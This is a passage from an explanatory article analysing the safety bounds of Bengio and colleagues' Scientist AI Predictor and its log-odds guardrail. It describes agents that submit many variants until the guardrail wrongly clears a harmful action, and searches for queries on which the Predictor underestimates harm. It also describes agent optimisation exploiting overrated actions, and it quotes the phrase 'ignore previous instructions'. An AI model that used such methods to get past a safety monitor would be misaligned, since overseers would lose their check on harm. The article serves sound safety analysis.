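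| Below 0.05% when the posterior is above 0.1% | 0.00019 | 5.2% | No limit |
| Below one in a million when the posterior is above 0.1% | 0.0059 | 0.17% | 17% |

To use any of these figures, a developer would have to estimate $J$, but calculating the exact posterior takes far too much compute. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this approximation error to future work.

### Guardrail questions about rare harms

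The last two rows matter because of the *guardrail*, a check that decides whether to release an answer. Ordinary program code queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by at least a threshold $\alpha$, the system withholds it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds the figure.

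Log-odds make the guardrail sensitive to small probabilities. Suppose that, according to the posterior, releasing an answer raises the probability of a disaster from one in a million to one in a thousand, which raises the log-odds by 6.9. If the Predictor's estimate is one in a million with or without the release, the guardrail detects no increase and releases the answer, although the Predictor's error is only 0.001. Bengio and colleagues recommend a safety margin for errors in the estimates, but with a margin of 0.1 in probability, a guardrail that had to keep the probability of disaster below 0.1% would withhold every answer.

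Density ratios for guardrail questions are also likely to be high. Each user query leads to two questions about harm, so harm questions make up two thirds of the Predictor's queries in deployment. If they make up 1% of training queries, they are about 67 times as common in deployment as in training. The required minimum share of training queries limits this overall ratio, but not the ratios for particular questions within the group. If questions about one toxin make up one training query in ten million, a $J$ of $10^{-6}$ allows an average excess loss of 10 nats on them, so the Predictor could be confidently wrong about all of them.

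Adding such questions to training would lower their ratios. This would be easier here than for ordinary predictors because the target depends only on the prior and the dataset, so the developer would need more computation but no new answers from experts. Someone would still have to think of the questions. Bengio describes a similar problem with hypotheses in an earlier essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. He considers it a serious danger that a network might give almost no probability to a plausible hypothesis that predicts harm. Sampling from the network wouldn't reveal this, because the network would almost never produce that hypothesis. He proposes also sampling from a more exploratory model and making sure the system considers every theory humans have already written down.

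Selecting queries by optimization can raise the ratios further. The Predictor is meant partly to check the actions of other AI agents. If this guardrail wrongly clears one harmful action in 10,000, an agent that submits 1,000 independent variants gets at least one through about 10% of the time. Bengio also told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the Predictor could become the basis of an agent if it were asked how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal. That agent would favour actions the Predictor overrates, as happens with reward models. Bengio and colleagues expect some protection against manipulation, since a text that reads "ignore previous instructions" enters the system only as a record that someone wrote those words. This doesn't prevent a search for queries on which the Predictor underestimates harm.

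### Dangerous Predictors

The main safety theorem doesn't depend on how well accuracy transfers between query distributions. It concerns the training process, which could produce many different Predictors because it involves random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the data. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm under the posterior by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with withholding every answer.

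They then sort Predictors into *loss bands*, groups with nearly the same value of $J$. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. Let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be a factor such that training never raises the dangerous share of any band by more than that factor. At every step of training,

$$\Pr[\text{the Predictor is dangerous}]\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

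Within each band, the dangerous share is at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over all bands is too. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

This is also a change-of-measure bound, with Predictors in place of queries. The distributions of Predictors before and after training correspond to $P$ and $Q$, and the "loss" is 1 for a dangerous Predictor and 0 for any other. An appendix to the paper shows that the dangerous share within a band grows by a factor equal to the average density ratio over that band's dangerous Predictors. $C_{\text{bad}}$ can therefore be much smaller than the largest ratio. Comparing Predictors within bands also removes the most obvious shift, since training is supposed to move probability from high losses to low ones.

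The theorem only requires $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be finite, which is a very weak condition. In the example, even if training made every Predictor in a band dangerous, a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of one billion would satisfy this condition, and the bound would be 1. The safety argument therefore depends on reasons to expect both factors to be small enough.

### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, the guardrail checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm to 100 users requires it to wrongly accept 100 replies to each user. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 errors is $10^{-20000}$.

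They call this a heuristic, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors on related queries are often linked, and a single defect could cause all 10,000. If a Predictor's estimates of harm don't depend on which reply the chatbot sends, the two estimates that the guardrail compares are always equal, so it accepts every reply. Bengio and colleagues suggest that networks whose initial answers are near 50% should rarely be dangerous, because a false "safe" requires a low probability of harm. That would be true if the guardrail used a single probability, but it uses the difference between two, so it also accepts a reply when the Predictor gives 50% for both. If many untrained Predictors are like this, $R_{\text{shell}}$ could be large. Training should correct the defect, since the defect raises the loss on questions about harm. A sharper version of the theorem reflects this by weighting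 each band by its probability after training, so high-loss bands matter less as training proceeds.

The paper also gives a geometric argument. In its simplest form, the Predictor's deviations from the posterior point in a random direction in $d$ dimensions, of which $m$ are relevant to the harm. On average, a share $m/d$ of the squared deviation is in the relevant dimensions. The probability that this share reaches a higher value $v$ is at most

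$$\exp\!\left(-\frac d2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(v\,\|\,m/d\big)\right),$$

where KL is the divergence between two biased coins. Take $d=1{,}000{,}000$ and $m=10{,}000$, so that the average share is 1%. If a Predictor is dangerous only when half of its squared deviation is in the relevant dimensions, the bound is about $e^{-807{,}000}$. If 2% is enough, it is $e^{-1{,}957}$.

Both numbers are tiny, but many patterns of error may lead to the same harm, and the bound has to be multiplied by the number of such patterns. Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of that number to be of order $m$. A logarithm of 10,000 would hardly matter if harm requires half of the total deviation, but it would make the bound useless if 2% is enough. The smaller share is more plausible when the total deviation is large, because even a small part of it may then cause harm. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that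 the argument weakens if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

### Why training might not favour them

The case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ depends on *consequence-invariance*, which requires that developers not reward, rank or select Predictors according to what happens when people use their answers. LawZero explains the danger with the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict the result of the team's match. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. A Predictor trained only on a fixed dataset gets no reward for influencing events in this way.

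Without such a reward, training can favour dangerous Predictors only indirectly, for example if they happen to have larger gradients than others with the same loss. The appendix assumes that, within a band, training changes the probabilities only through such features. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is then at most the largest factor by which knowing the features could raise the probability that a Predictor is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues argue that this factor should be modest, but they don't prove it. Consequence-invariance also applies only to how developers select Predictors. Users and other AI agents can still select queries by their consequences, so it doesn't limit the density ratio between query distributions.

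Experiments could refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors independently and searching for dangerous ones in narrow loss bands. Finding none would be weak evidence that they are rare. Even if 1,000 independent runs produced no dangerous Predictor, and the tests could detect one reliably, the probability that a run produces one could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence.

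### What each argument covers

The density-ratio bound applies to a single trained Predictor and limits how often it makes large errors, whatever their cause. We can't tell from the bound whether the remaining errors would combine to cause harm. The safety theorem limits the probability that training produces a harmful combination, but a Predictor can be safe in this sense and still give poor answers.

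The theorem still holds when a single mistake is enough to cause a disaster, but there is no longer a reason to expect a tiny $R_{\text{shell}}$, because the harm requires no coordination. Protection against such mistakes therefore depends mainly on the accuracy argument. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) accordingly states that the safety case doesn't by itself cover one-off honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

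Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small. As the Predictor approaches the posterior, the guarded system's risk approaches the risk it would have with the posterior. This result does depend on the Predictor's accuracy, so errors on deployment queries matter again after finite training.

Both safety results also need the guardrail to work well when the Predictor is perfect. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this. If the system releases 1,000 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the increases add up, the odds of harm grow about 22,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat a limit on the total risk under the posterior as a separate condition, which developers would have to check or assume for each use.

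The posterior may also be a poor guide to what an action would cause. The forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, which criticizes an earlier version of the proposal, argues that a system can't find the correct causal model from data without causal assumptions or experiments of its own. A commenter replied that useful assumptions, such as that causes generally precede their effects, are easy to find. In his essay, Bengio notes that several causal models can fit even unlimited observational data, and he concludes that the system should keep track of all the plausible ones.

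The guardrail can then act cautiously even when the correct causal model is uncertain. Suppose the posterior assigns 1% probability to a causal model in which releasing an answer leads to disaster, and the risk is otherwise one in a million. Releasing the answer raises the log-odds of disaster by about 9, so the guardrail should withhold it. But this requires the Predictor to reproduce that 1% accurately.
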